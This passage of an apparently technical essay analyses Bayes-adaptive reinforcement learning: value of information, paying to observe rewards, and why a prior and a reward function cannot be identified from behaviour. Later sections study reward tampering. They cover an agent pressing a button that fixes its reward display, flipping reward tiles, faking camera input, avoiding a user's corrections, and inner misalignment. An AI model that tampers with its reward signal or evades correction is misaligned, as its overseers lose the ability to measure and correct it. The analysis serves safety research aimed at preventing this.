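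$$V^*(s_t,h_t) = V^*(s_t,h_0) + \left[V^*(s_t,h_t) - V^*(s_t,h_0)\right]$$

The first term, the *value of opportunity*, is the value of being in this place with only the initial beliefs. The bracketed term, the *value of information*, is how much everything the agent has learned since then changes that value. For the caterpillar, with $\gamma = 0.95$ and a 10% chance that the bush is rich, the two terms have the following values.

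| Situation | Opportunity | Information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the weed, nothing learned | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| At the bush, before the first bite | 637 | 0 | 637 |
| At the bush, which proved rich | 637 | 2,363 | 3,000 |
| At the bush, which proved bare | 637 | −243 | 394 |

The value of information is −243 when the bush is bare because the definition compares the caterpillar's prospects after the news with its prospects before. Bad news therefore counts as a loss, even though the caterpillar can use it by going back to the weed. Averaged over the two outcomes, the value of information is positive, at about 18. The opportunity column also includes the benefit of learning that still lies ahead, which is why the weed is worth 600 at the start rather than the 420 that the caterpillar would get by staying there forever.

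A caterpillar that could never tell whether a meal had fed it should stay on the weed, for an expected reward of 420. Being able to tell therefore adds 180 to the expected reward. The certainty-equivalent agent, which plans as though its beliefs will never change, also stays on the weed, and this is the right choice when rewards are hidden.

That agent would choose wrongly even if it started at the bush. It values leaving immediately at 394, and taking a bite before leaving at 15 + 0.95 × 394, or about 389 (Lidayan and colleagues print 369, an arithmetic error). So it leaves without taking a bite, even though a bite is worth 637 to an agent that will act on the result. According to Lidayan and colleagues, many standard learning algorithms plan this way, which helps explain why designers often add bonuses for exploring.

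An agent can learn about reward from evidence other than rewards. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a robot learns from a human's behaviour, and the human may give up some reward to make that behaviour more informative. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so that a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51. Making two staples is then worth 1.02, and making one of each item is worth 1. But a robot that sees two staples will make 90 more, worth 45.9, while one that sees one of each will make 50 of each, worth 50. The human therefore does better to make one of each, giving up 0.02 at first to gain 4.1 from what the robot makes.

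### Paying to see the reward

In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), the agent picks an action at each step and decides whether to observe the reward that follows. It aims for the highest total reward, seen and unseen, minus a fixed amount $c$ for each reward it observes. This setup is meant for cases where a person has to supply the reward, or where measuring it takes an expensive medical test.

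On the three-lever machine at even odds, the agent should pay $c$ to look once, on the first pull, if $c$ is below 0.7. With a prior of 0.8 on A, it should do so only if $c$ is below 0.4. It gains nothing by waiting, because at even odds a look is worth only 0.3 with two pulls left and nothing with one. Krueger and colleagues argue that the best strategy for bandits in general is to pay to look for a while and then stop for good. An agent that skips a look knows no more at the next step and has less time to use what it might learn.

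This is the ordinary Bayes-adaptive problem when looking carries no penalty. If the penalty is large enough, the agent never looks and picks the lever that is best under the prior, as it does when the counter is covered.

It is hard to decide when to stop paying for looks, because several looks may be worth buying even when one is worthless. Suppose an agent at the two-lever machine, with payout rates of 0.9 and 0.1, is 95% sure that the left lever is better. A single failure on left lowers the odds from 19 to 1 to about 2 to 1, so the agent still prefers left. Since no single result can change its choice, an agent that values looks one at a time will never buy one, even though two failures in a row would change its choice. Krueger and colleagues propose a rule of thumb in which the agent estimates how many looks it would take to change its mind, and pays if they would cost less than some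 multiple of the expected loss from settling now. In their tests the rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it held up better across different prices.

An agent that uses posterior sampling cannot decide whether to give up reward for evidence about its reward function, because it acts as though one hypothesis were certain and so has no reason to do so.

An agent should not give up anything to observe a reward that cannot change its actions. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so learning the reward for that position could never alter a move. Krueger and colleagues built an environment with a long corridor that forks at the end. Only the rewards at the two ends of the fork are worth observing, because the agent has to walk the corridor whichever end it chooses.

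### A tree with one good leaf

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Markovian*, give the most extreme example of what an agent gains by adapting to evidence. They study language models that solve mathematics problems step by step and sometimes go back to try another approach. They model this process as a tree that splits in two at each of $T$ levels, giving $2^T$ leaves, exactly one of which is worth 1. They prove that an adaptive policy can earn an expected return of 1, while the best memoryless policy, which chooses using only the current node, earns $1/2^T$, or 1/1,024 with ten levels.

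The proof assumes that every leaf is equally likely to be the one with the reward and that the agent sees the reward when it reaches a leaf. From a wrong leaf, it can jump back to the top of the tree. There is no discounting, so a late success counts as much as an early one, and the episode ends when the agent finds the reward. The adaptive policy tries a leaf, rules it out if it gives no reward, and tries another.

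Zhang and colleagues state the lower figure for every memoryless policy, but they calculate it as though the policy went down the tree only once. The figure holds for a deterministic policy, which takes the same path after each jump back to the top. A memoryless policy that chooses branches at random usually reaches a different leaf on each attempt, and in 1,024 attempts on the ten-level tree it finds the reward about 63% of the time. With the same number of attempts, the adaptive policy earns at most about 1.6 times as much. Its advantage is therefore exponential only over deterministic memoryless policies.

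The tree also shows how hard it is to hide a reward. The episode ends at the good leaf, so an agent that is still going after visiting a leaf can infer that the leaf was wrong. It can do this without a reward signal, as long as it remembers where it has been. A small experiment by Zhang and colleagues relies on the same clue. A network had to output a target symbol three times in a row within 29 steps, and the test target had never been a target in training. Ordinary reinforcement learning memorised the training answers and failed. Their Bayes-adaptive method produced a network that kept trying new triplets, because an unfinished episode meant that no triplet so far had been right.

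Zhang and colleagues note that a model working on a real mathematics problem gets no rewards at test time, so whatever it has learned about them has to be in its weights. Their method improved accuracy on real problems only slightly. A model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 60.3% across four benchmarks, compared with 58.4% for a standard method, although in the best case their method reached a given accuracy with half as many tokens.

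### Rewards in training, none at test

Jan Leike, one of Krueger's co-authors, describes this situation in general terms in *What is inner alignment?* He makes one change to the meta-training recipe. The network never receives rewards as an input, in training or afterwards, although the designer still uses them to adjust its weights. To do well, the network has to learn how its other observations relate to reward, so its weights come to contain an estimate of the reward function, which the designer may be unable to find or read.

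Leike's simplest example is a family of bandits whose levers return a list of numbers $o$ instead of a reward. The reward is $f(o)$, where the function $f$ is the same for every bandit. A successful network must approximate $f$. If the bandits used in testing return numbers unlike any in training, the approximation may be badly wrong, and the network will competently pursue the wrong outcomes. Leike calls this *inner misalignment*, meaning that the reward function the network has implicitly learned differs from the one its designer wants. He cites a maze experiment as the best evidence for it at the time.

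Suppose the three-lever machine has a lamp that, in training, turned green after every risky pull that paid and red after every one that did not. With the counter covered, an agent that has learned this earns 2.5, as much as it would if it could see the rewards. If someone then reverses the lamp's wiring, the agent leaves the good lever when it finds it and stays on the bad one, earning an average of 0.5. It would have earned 1.8 by ignoring the lamp. It never discovers the error, because the link between lamp and reward was part of its prior and only a visible reward could contradict it.

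Even when all goes well, "get outcomes that score highly on $f$" seems to describe Leike's bandit agent better than "get whatever this environment rewards". The function $f$ never changes. Only the numbers each lever produces vary, and the agent is unsure about their means. The second phrase more closely fits another of his examples, a language model that learns to play new board games from written rules. What counts as winning changes from game to game, and the rules are the model's evidence about it. But the model still depends on a way of reading rules that it learned in training. If players describe a game in an unfamiliar way, it may plan well for the wrong goal.

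Leike's remedy is to retrain the network on the new tasks with a reward function that people trust there, so that the evidence updates its weights instead of its memory. For this to work, someone has to notice soon enough that the tasks have changed. Leike points out that the network's own behaviour can change the tasks, for example if a rude game-playing model drives away some players and those who stay prefer different games.

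A Bayes-adaptive agent maximises "whatever the current environment rewards" only while it keeps receiving evidence about reward. Once the evidence stops, it maximises a fixed average over the possible reward functions, weighted according to its prior and the evidence it has already seen. Its model must also assign nonzero probability to any result it might see. After one risky pull on the three-lever machine, the agent is certain of either A or B. If someone then swapped the levers, the agent would see a result to which it had assigned probability zero, and Bayes' rule is undefined for such a result.

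While the counter stays covered, the agent makes the same choices as one with a fixed goal of pulling left. The two would act differently only if evidence returned. Suppose the agent with a prior of 0.8 on A is on a machine where B holds, and the counter is uncovered with two pulls remaining. It pulls the left lever, sees a 0 and switches to the right lever. An agent that simply wanted to pull left would pull the left lever again.

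## Different objectives that recommend the same behaviour

Even with the counter in view, an observer cannot identify a Bayes-adaptive agent's objective from its choices. The observer could record what the agent does after every possible history and still explain those choices with many priors and reward functions, or with no unknown reward function.

### Trading probability against stakes

On the three-lever machine at even odds, the agent may pull as it does because it gives A and B equal probability and cares equally about payouts under each. Or it may give A a probability of only 0.2 but care four times as much about what happens if A is true. Both explanations predict the same pulls.

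The general recipe is to multiply each candidate reward function $R_i$ by a positive number $c_i$, divide its prior $p_i$ by the same number, and rescale the priors so that they sum to 1:

$$R'_i = c_i R_i, \qquad p'_i = \frac{p_i}{c_i Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j \frac{p_j}{c_j}$$

In the task-average form of the objective, each $c_i$ then cancels:

$$\sum_i p'_i\, J'_i(\pi) = \sum_i \frac{p_i}{c_i Z}\, c_i J_i(\pi) = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_i p_i\, J_i(\pi)$$

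The value of every policy changes by the same factor, $1/Z$, so their ranking stays the same. In the example, $Z = 0.5/4 + 0.5 = 0.625$, so every total grows by a factor of 1.6.

| Policy for three pulls | Prior 0.5 on A, original payoffs | Prior 0.2 on A, A's payoffs times 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Explore first | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Safe once, then explore | 2.1 | 3.36 |
| Safe every time | 1.8 | 2.88 |

Higher stakes can still offset a lower prior probability after the agent learns. On the two-lever machine, an agent that starts at even odds is 90% sure that left is the good lever after one payout from it. An agent that starts at 20%, with four times as much at stake if left is good, is only 69% sure after the same payout. But its higher stakes make left outweigh right by nine to one (4 × 69% against 31%), the same ratio as the first agent's 90% to 10%.

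The recipe changes how much the rewards are worth to the agent, but not the numbers it sees. If the counter showed A's payoffs multiplied by four, the safe lever would display 2.4 under A and 0.6 under B, so a single safe pull would reveal which function held. Pulling it first would then earn 4.16, more than the 4.0 from exploring with a risky lever. On the signal reading, where the agent's goal is the number on the counter, a displayed 1 is worth the same under A and B, so the recipe doesn't apply. On the latent-function reading, the agent's choices don't determine how much satisfying A is worth relative to satisfying B. Any prior that gives both functions some probability will fit those choices, given suitable stakes. An agent that is 99% sure of B but cares 99 times as much about A behaves like the agent at even odds.

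Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if a person's preferences among bets satisfy certain postulates, the person acts as though maximising expected utility under one particular set of probabilities. Aumann (1987), in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, sketched what became the standard counterexample, about a man whose wife faces a dangerous operation. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, works through several versions. In one, the husband thinks survival and death equally likely, but if his wife died he would enjoy everything money buys half as much. He therefore prefers to bet on her survival. His bets satisfy all of Savage's postulates, and anyone applying Savage's method to them would conclude that he thinks survival twice as likely as death.

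In another version, the husband would be so devastated by his wife's death that money would no longer matter to him. He then never bets on her death, and Savage's method gives it a probability of zero. In the same way, an agent that ignores the possibility of B may be certain that B is false, or may regard every outcome under B as equally good. Baccelli concludes that only one inference from such bets is safe, namely that if what happens under some event affects a person's choices, the person gives that event a probability above zero. He notes that Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane discussed the problem in 1990, but that decision theorists rarely acknowledge how far it reaches. Tsakas (2025) makes the general point that choices reveal beliefs only if the observer assumes that utility does not depend on which state of the world is true.

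What an agent will give up for evidence may reveal more about its objective, but it doesn't distinguish the two agents in the lever example. *Can One Hear the Shape of a Decision Problem?* (2024) examines how far a Bayesian agent's ranking of information sources determines its utility function. The ranking reveals a good deal, but it leaves some ambiguity that can be removed only by measuring how much more utility the agent gains from one source than from another. With the levers, seeing the rewards is worth 0.7 to the agent at even odds and 1.12 to the agent with a prior of 0.2, which is again 1.6 times as much. A fee for looking grows by the same factor, because it also counts four times under A, so the two agents pay to look in the same cases.

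### Rewards that cancel out

Designers often add extra rewards to speed up training, and some of these can never change which policy is best. Lidayan and colleagues identify them by means of a *potential* $\phi$, a function that assigns a number to each history. After every step, the agent's score gains the difference

$$F(h_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\phi(h_{t+1}) - \phi(h_t)$$

Over $n$ steps, every potential between the first and the last enters the discounted sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

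$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t F(h_{t+1}) = \gamma^n \phi(h_n) - \phi(h_0)$$

The agent cannot influence $\phi(h_0)$. If the horizon is infinite, $\gamma < 1$, and the potential is bounded, the other term goes to zero, so every policy's value shifts by the same constant.

Lidayan and colleagues prove that reward additions of this form always preserve the Bayes-optimal policy, and that no other additions do so in every environment. Their theorem assumes that the agent's history contains only the ordinary rewards, because the added rewards could otherwise serve as evidence. Other additions may still preserve the optimal policy in a particular environment. For example, adding 0.1 to the reward for every safe pull on the three-lever machine does not have this form, but exploring first remains best.

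With a finite horizon, the leftover term $\gamma^n \phi(h_n)$ can differ between policies. Lidayan and colleagues show that maximising the shaped total can therefore lose up to $2\gamma^n$ times the potential's largest absolute value. The loss disappears if the designer sets the potential to zero at the last step.

Suppose the agent gets extra reward for becoming certain. Let the potential $\phi$ be minus the agent's uncertainty in bits, so it is −1 at even odds and 0 once the agent knows which function holds, and let $\gamma$ be 1. With one pull left, a risky lever is worth 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and the safe lever still 0.6, so the agent explores when it shouldn't. If $\phi$ instead goes to 0 after the last pull whatever the agent has learned, the safe pull also gains 1, and the safe lever is best again, at 1.6 to 1.5. So an observer cannot tell an agent that cares only about payouts from one that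 also earns points for knowledge, provided the second agent also receives, at the end, the points for anything it hasn't learned.

Lidayan and colleagues tested the theorem by training recurrent networks on two-lever machines with payout rates of 0.9 and 0.1 and ten pulls each. Without shaping, the networks tried both levers too often at first and gradually stopped doing so. The researchers then used the number of pulls on whichever lever paid out first as a potential, resetting it to zero on the tenth pull. The networks learned to stick with a good lever sooner and still reached the optimal strategy. When the researchers instead gave the same count directly as a reward, the networks stuck with the first lever to pay out too firmly. If the bad lever paid out first, they could score highest by continuing to pull it regardless of later payouts, and their performance never reached the optimum.

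In all these runs the network saw only ordinary payouts, while the training algorithm saw the extra rewards. Two designers could therefore train with different rewards, one with the potential and one without, and get agents that behave identically, so no one could tell from the trained policy which rewards had been used.

### One fixed utility and no unknown reward function

The problem can also be described without an unknown reward function. On the usual account of the three-lever machine, either A or B holds before the first pull and the agent doesn't know which. On the alternative account, the machine flips a fair coin the first time anyone pulls a risky lever to decide whether that lever pays, and the result stays fixed from then on. Any given sequence of pulls and payouts has the same probability under both accounts.

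On the second account the agent knows exactly what it is after, which is a high value of one fixed function of the history:

$$U(h) = \sum_{t=0}^{H^+-1} \gamma^t r_{t+1}$$

The agent chooses the policy that maximises the average of $U$, weighting each possible history by its probability under its model. For three pulls there are 53 possible histories, so $U$ is a table of 53 numbers that is the same for every machine. The agent is unsure only how the machine will respond. Lidayan and colleagues' caterpillar works the same way, because in their formulation over histories the bush's unknown reward becomes a random event at the first bite.

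The construction doesn't require the agent to see its rewards. If some of them are hidden, $U(h)$ can be the expected return given the history. When the counter is covered and the odds are even, $U(h)$ increases by 0.6 for each safe pull and 0.5 for each risky one. The prior is then part of the utility.

The rewriting turns uncertainty about what counts as success into uncertainty about means, without changing any of the agent's pulls. The coin-flip story may be false, since an engineer might open the machine and find a switch already set to A. But the agent's choices would not reveal this, even if the agent could look at the switch, because the story could then have the coin fall at the moment the agent looks. The difference lies in what is true of the machine, and perhaps in how the agent represents it.

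### Rules that only count

A policy can also match the Bayes-optimal one without using explicit probabilities. The rule "pull left, and change levers after one failure" makes the same choices that a Bayes-optimal agent may make with three pulls at even odds, and it earns the same 2.5.

A simple counting rule is also exactly Bayes-optimal on the noisier two-lever machine. The agent keeps a tally that goes up by one when left pays or right fails, and down by one when left fails or right pays. It pulls left when the tally is positive, right when it is negative, and either lever at zero. A payout from left and a failure on right are equally likely and equally strong evidence, nine to one in favour of left, so the agent learns the same amount from either lever and loses nothing by always pulling the one that currently looks better. Someone who thinks the agent has beliefs can reply that the tally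 is a belief, because it records how many times to multiply the odds by nine. Someone else can call it a counter. They disagree about how to describe the agent but predict the same pulls.

Cruder rules can score almost as well as the tally. Over 100 pulls, the tally earns about 89.4 payouts on average, and "change levers after three failures in a row" earns about 88.3. The two rules do differ after some histories. After twenty straight payouts from the left lever, the tally would favour the right lever only once later failures outnumbered later payouts by 21, while the cruder rule switches after three failures in a row. But if left is the good lever, the next three pulls all fail only once in a thousand times, so training would rarely penalise a network for following the cruder rule. The networks that Wang and colleagues trained also scored somewhat below exact Bayesian calculation, so a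 near-optimal score alone cannot rule out that a network follows a cruder rule.

### Separating the planner from the reward function

So far, the observer has mostly assumed that the agent is trying to maximise something and is good at it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can still infer without that assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which is any procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. The pair fits the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

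Their first theorem is that, for any policy and any reward function whatever, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that outputs $\pi$ no matter what reward function it receives. They write about inferring human preferences, using policies that depend only on the current state, but they note that the state can contain the whole history. The result therefore covers Bayes-adaptive agents. On the three-lever machine, all of these pairs yield "pull left, stay if it pays, otherwise move right":

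| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Maximise expected return | The machine's payouts |
| Output this policy, whatever the reward function | Zero for everything |
| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what this policy does, 0 for anything else |
| Minimise expected return | The machine's payouts with the sign reversed |

The last row describes an agent that wants to avoid payouts but always chooses the action that is worst for avoiding them. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't justify dismissing this row, or the second and third, although most people would dismiss all three because the first seems much simpler. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Given any program for a pair that fits, a few extra lines can run the planner on the reward function to obtain the policy, and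 a few more can build the second or third row from that policy. These degenerate pairs are therefore never much more complex than the simplest pair that fits. Reversing the sign of both the reward function and the planner also takes only a few lines, so any sensible explanation has an opposite of about the same complexity. How many lines count as "a few" depends on the programming language, and the argument assumes a reasonable one.

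For humans, Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to spell out people's biases, including why irrelevant numbers sway what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They argue for this informally and don't prove it. The conjecture seems weaker for a Bayes-optimal agent on a lever machine, because the agent has no biases to list. "Maximise expected payouts under this prior" is a very short program, and running it may be the easiest way to specify the policy. A preference for simplicity would then leave the sensible pair tied with its rivals, whereas for humans it might favour a wrong one. A trained network that falls short of the optimum is somewhere in between, because an explanation of its behaviour also has to cover its mistakes.

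Competing explanations of the same behaviour can each be plausible. Given Rigter and colleagues' result on caution, an observer who has to infer both the planner and the prior may be unable to tell whether an agent dislikes risk or expects the worst.

Watching the agent in more environments does not generally help, because its behaviour can still be explained by different reward functions paired with different planners. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that if someone uses the inferred reward function to act on another's behalf, mistaking a reward function for its opposite is about as harmful as a mistake can be. They propose adopting what they call normative assumptions, made in advance, about what reasonable planning or plausible goals look like. They argue that people who agree about one another's preferences must already share such assumptions, since observation could not have supplied them.

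### Assumptions that narrow the choice

The simplest assumption fixes the scale of rewards. An observer might require the best lever to be worth 1 under every candidate reward function, which rules out multiplying A by four. The observer can then infer a single prior if they already know the candidates apart from their scale and the agent's choices are varied enough. But the inferred prior depends on the convention. Suppose the best lever is worth 1 under both A and B, but B gives the left lever 0.5 instead of 0. If the observer infers even odds under this convention, they would infer a prior of 2/3 on A from the same behaviour under a convention that sets the gap between the best and worst levers to 1. B's gap is only 0.5, so the second convention doubles that gap and halves B's weight relative to A.

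Baccelli objects to treating such a convention as a discovery about the agent. Savage's postulates ensure that an observer can always choose a utility that is the same in every state, but they don't justify that choice. Baccelli also doesn't think simplicity can justify it in the usual way, by excusing small errors of prediction, because the rival descriptions make identical predictions. The designer of a meta-trained agent may have records of the actual frequency and payoffs of each task. From these we can tell what the designer did, but not which description is true of the agent. Suppose one designer presented A in half the tasks, and another presented it in a fifth of them but gave its rewards four times the weight in training. The same network would be optimal for both, as long as it saw the same counter.

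A stronger approach comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers reward functions from behaviour. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh give three reasons why one policy in one environment cannot determine a reward function. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, multiplying a reward function by a positive number does not change which policies are optimal, and two different reward functions may favour the same actions. If rewards depend only on the state, observing the agent in several well-chosen environments removes the third problem and determines the reward function up to a scale and an additive constant. The trade with the prior relies on this undetermined scale.

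Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, recover the scale as well by studying an agent that chooses partly at random. It maximises return plus a bonus, with weight $\lambda$, for keeping its choices unpredictable, so it picks better actions more often but never picks one with certainty. How often it does so reveals how much better they are. Cao and colleagues show that one policy $\pi$ still fits many reward functions, namely every function of the form

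$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

where the observer may choose $v$, the value of being in each state, freely. The choice of $v$ moves reward between the present and the future much as a shaping potential does. A second policy removes this freedom if it comes from an agent with the same reward function but a different discount factor, or from one facing a sufficiently different environment. The two policies then determine the reward function up to an added constant.

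The randomness also means that probability and stakes are no longer interchangeable. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and the agent is certain of A, with one pull remaining. It pulls the left lever 49% of the time with the original payoffs, and 82% of the time if A's payoffs are multiplied by four. An observer could therefore tell that the stakes under A are higher. But this inference assumes that the bonus for unpredictability is worth the same under A and B. If the bonus also counted four times as much under A, the agent would again pull the left lever 49% of the time. So the observer has still assumed a scale, though perhaps a more natural one than "the best lever is worth 1".

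Cao and colleagues also assume that the observer knows the transition probabilities. For a Bayes-adaptive agent, those are the probabilities of moving between hyperstates, and they depend on the agent's prior, so an observer who does not know the prior does not know them. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the two usual approaches. The observer can assume that the agent's beliefs match the actual frequencies and infer its rewards, or treat the rewards as known and infer its beliefs. The first assumption is fairly plausible for a network on its training tasks, because training favours policies suited to the actual frequencies, but it assumes the prior that the observer wanted to find.

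In practice, a designer can't change the discount factor of a frozen network. They can train a second network with a different discount factor, but then they have to assume that both networks ended up with the same reward function. Testing one network in very different environments avoids that problem, but the method requires the network to act optimally, and it may no longer do so there.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reviews work showing that some predictions about behaviour in changed circumstances are the same under every reward function that fits the observed behaviour. Both accounts of the three-lever agent, one with a prior of 0.5 on A and the other with a prior of 0.2 and quadruple stakes under A, predict the same pulls however many pulls remain and whether or not someone covers the counter. Their predictions can differ if someone sets the agent's beliefs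 directly. Suppose an engineer sets them to even odds with one pull left. On the first account this changes nothing, and the agent pulls the safe lever, which is worth 0.6 against 0.5 for the left lever. On the second, A still counts four times as much, so the left lever is worth 2 and the safe lever 1.5, and the agent pulls the left lever.

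## Situations in which the readings recommend different actions

Engineers can rarely set an agent's beliefs directly, but they can often interfere with its counter. When they do, the signal and latent-function readings recommend different pulls. The standard mathematics cannot describe a faulty counter, because it uses the same symbol for both the number on the counter and the reward a pull has earned.

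### One symbol for two things

In the standard objective, the agent updates its beliefs on $r_{t+1}$ and also includes it in the sum it maximizes. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) presents the problem as a diagram in which a hidden parameter, the unknown reward function, determines each reward the agent receives. In that diagram, rewards come from the true function whatever the agent does, so getting high rewards and satisfying the function are the same goal. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* treats reward as part of what the agent perceives and defines the agent's goal as receiving as much of it as possible, which is the signal reading.

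Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, use two symbols. The *inner reward* $\check r$ is what the true function assigns. The *observed reward* is $r = d(\check r)$, where $d$ stands for whatever the machinery does to the number on its way to the agent. A sound counter leaves the number alone, while a counter stuck at 1 turns every number into 1. On the signal reading, the agent's objective is still the received-reward form, which adds up $r$. On the latent-function reading, the agent adds up the inner rewards instead:

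$$J_{\text{latent}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \check r_{t+1}\right]$$

An agent that corrupts its own counter to see higher numbers is *wireheading*. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses the word only for interfering with how rewards are computed or observed, not for exploiting a reward function that measures the wrong thing.

### The button

Suppose the three-lever machine also has a button. Pressing it uses one pull and earns nothing under either A or B, but it permanently fixes the display at 1, starting with the press itself. The agent knows all this, has three pulls, and thinks A and B are equally likely.

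| First move, with the best choices afterwards | Total on the display | Total under the true function |
|---|---|---|
| Press the button | 3 | 1.2 |
| Pull left or right | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Pull the safe lever | 2.6 or 2.1 | 2.1 |

An agent that wants the signal presses the button at once, because it then sees three 1s, for a total of 3, compared with an average of 2.5 from exploring and 2.6 from pulling the safe lever once before pressing. An agent that wants the function satisfied gets nothing from the press and can learn nothing from the two pulls that remain. Its best option then is to pull the safe lever twice, for 1.2, so it explores instead of pressing.

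Pressing the button gains the signal-seeking agent 0.5, exactly the amount it loses by not knowing the reward function. If it knew that A held, it would see three 1s anyway and have no reason to press. Uncertainty about reward can therefore add to the agent's motive to tamper. But if the button set the display to 2, the agent would press it whatever it knew about the reward function. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a general version of this result for agents that plan over beliefs: an action that fixes all later rewards above anything the agent could get legitimately beats every plan without it. Capping the reward may not be enough in practice, since the standard learner in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) wireheaded a capped signal.

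The other agent protects the display only because it provides evidence. Even if pressing the button did not use up a pull, the agent would still refuse to press it at even odds, because being unable to see its rewards would lower its expected reward by 0.7. Once it knew that A held, it would not care whether anyone pressed the button.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues study the same conflict in a small grid. The agent moves rocks and diamonds by walking into them, and its designers want diamonds but no rocks in a goal area. The numbers on two floor tiles determine how much each diamond and each rock in the goal area is worth. Stepping on a tile flips its number between −1 and 1. The numbers initially reward rocks instead of diamonds, but visiting a user in the grid sets them to their intended values, 1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks.

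A standard agent that maximises observed reward sets both numbers to 1 and collects everything. With one rock and one diamond in the goal area, it observes a reward of 2 at each step, while the intended function gives 0.

A *direct-learning* agent tries to satisfy the intended function, which it treats as an unknown that nothing in the grid can change. It uses the user's correction as evidence about that function. If it knows that the user is trustworthy, it visits the user as soon as possible and then collects diamonds. It gains nothing from stepping on the tiles, because they change the reward it receives but not the intended function.

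Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that judges the future by its current reward function. If it foresees that a new function would change its later behaviour, it avoids both the user and the tiles, and gathers rocks. An agent whose only goal was to gather rocks would do the same. We can infer a good deal about an agent's objective from its route through the grid.

Everitt and colleagues claim that a direct-learning agent has only one possible reason to influence the user's data, which is to make the data more informative about the intended function. The claim needs three assumptions:

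- The data affect the world only through the agent's own actions. If other people could read the data, the agent might alter them to make an impression.
- The intended function has no influence on how the world changes from state to state. Otherwise the agent might want the data for what they reveal about the world.
- The intended function does not score the data themselves. If it gave points for praise from the user, the agent would have a reason to extract praise.

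Even under these assumptions the agent may do harm, for example by forcing the user to answer questions.

According to Everitt and colleagues, tampering cannot be determined in a standard Markov decision process, so the grid alone does not establish whether the standard agent is tampering. If we know only the states, actions and observed rewards, stepping on certain tiles makes rocks valuable, and an agent that steps on them is playing well. To call this tampering, someone has to designate part of the environment as the reward function and say what the designers were relying on, which here is that the agent would neither avoid the user nor touch the tiles. Likewise, someone who saw only the displayed rewards would take the button for a fourth lever that gives a reward of 1 and makes the other levers give 1 as well.

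An agent can also leave the reward function alone and falsify its input. In another version of the grid, the reward function counts the diamonds in the agent's camera image, which covers four squares, and the agent can stick pictures of diamonds to the lens. A standard agent fills its view with fake diamonds and walks to the goal area. But it uses the same camera to find its way, so it has less reason to cover the lens. If the reward function had its own camera, the agent could falsify that camera's image without blocking its own view.

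### Agents built to pursue the function

The direct-learning design has a predecessor in the *value learner* of Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*. Dewey objects that ordinary reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is to maximise reward, which is not what people want from them. A value learner instead has a pool of possible utility functions, and its designer tells it what counts as evidence for each. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, writes the rule for agents of this kind as choosing the action $a$ that maximises

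$$\sum_w P(w \mid e,a) \sum_u P(u \mid w)\, u(w)$$

Here $w$ is a complete course of events, $e$ is the evidence so far, and $P(u \mid w)$ is the probability that $u$ is the correct utility function if events go that way. No reward signal appears in the sum, so a number on a counter matters only if it changes $P(u \mid w)$.

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot's evidence about its reward function comes from human behaviour. Its payoff is the human's actual reward, which depends on a randomly drawn parameter that stays fixed. The robot should not adopt the human's desires as its own. For example, if it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it should bring coffee without wanting any itself. Learning this changes the robot's information but not its objective of serving that person. If the robot works as designed,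 the latent-function reading is true of it.

### What the designer has to specify

A value learner can still press the button if it misreads the display. Everitt and Hutter analyse one that takes each observed reward at face value, so that when it sees $r$ in state $s$, it concludes that $s$ is worth $r$. Averaging over its updated beliefs then gives

$$\sum_u P(u \mid s,r)\,u(s) = r$$

The agent treats the reward it sees as proof of what its action achieved, so its estimate of what an action achieves always equals the reward it expects to see. It therefore ranks actions exactly as a plain reward maximiser does. Suppose it gives a 1% chance to a reward function under which pressing a button is worth 1. It knows that the display will show 1 after a press and that it will then take this number as proof, so it values the press at 1 in advance.

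The learner is certain that the display will show 1 if it presses the button, but it gives only a 1% chance that pressing deserves a reward of 1. Everitt and Hutter use this mismatch as a safeguard. Their modified agent may consider only actions for which each possible reward is as likely to be displayed as it is to be deserved, which rules out pressing the button. They prove that this removes the incentive to wirehead in a simple case with one action and one reward, but leave open how a designer could reliably specify beliefs that agree whenever the counter is sound.

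A designer could instead correct the *likelihood*, the agent's assumption about how probable each observation is under each reward function. If the agent knows that the display shows 1 after a press whatever the reward function is, the 1 is no evidence about that function, and the press is worth only 0.01. The designer has to supply this assumption because the agent cannot learn it from its own data. As Everitt and colleagues point out, the agent never observes the true rewards, so it has nothing to check the display against.

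For data from people, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest deriving the likelihood from the assumption that people act more or less rationally for their goals. Everitt and colleagues reply that this does not describe data the agent has corrupted. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that even accurate data from a rational person can leave the agent uncertain of the person's goal, because the best action for that goal may also be best for another.

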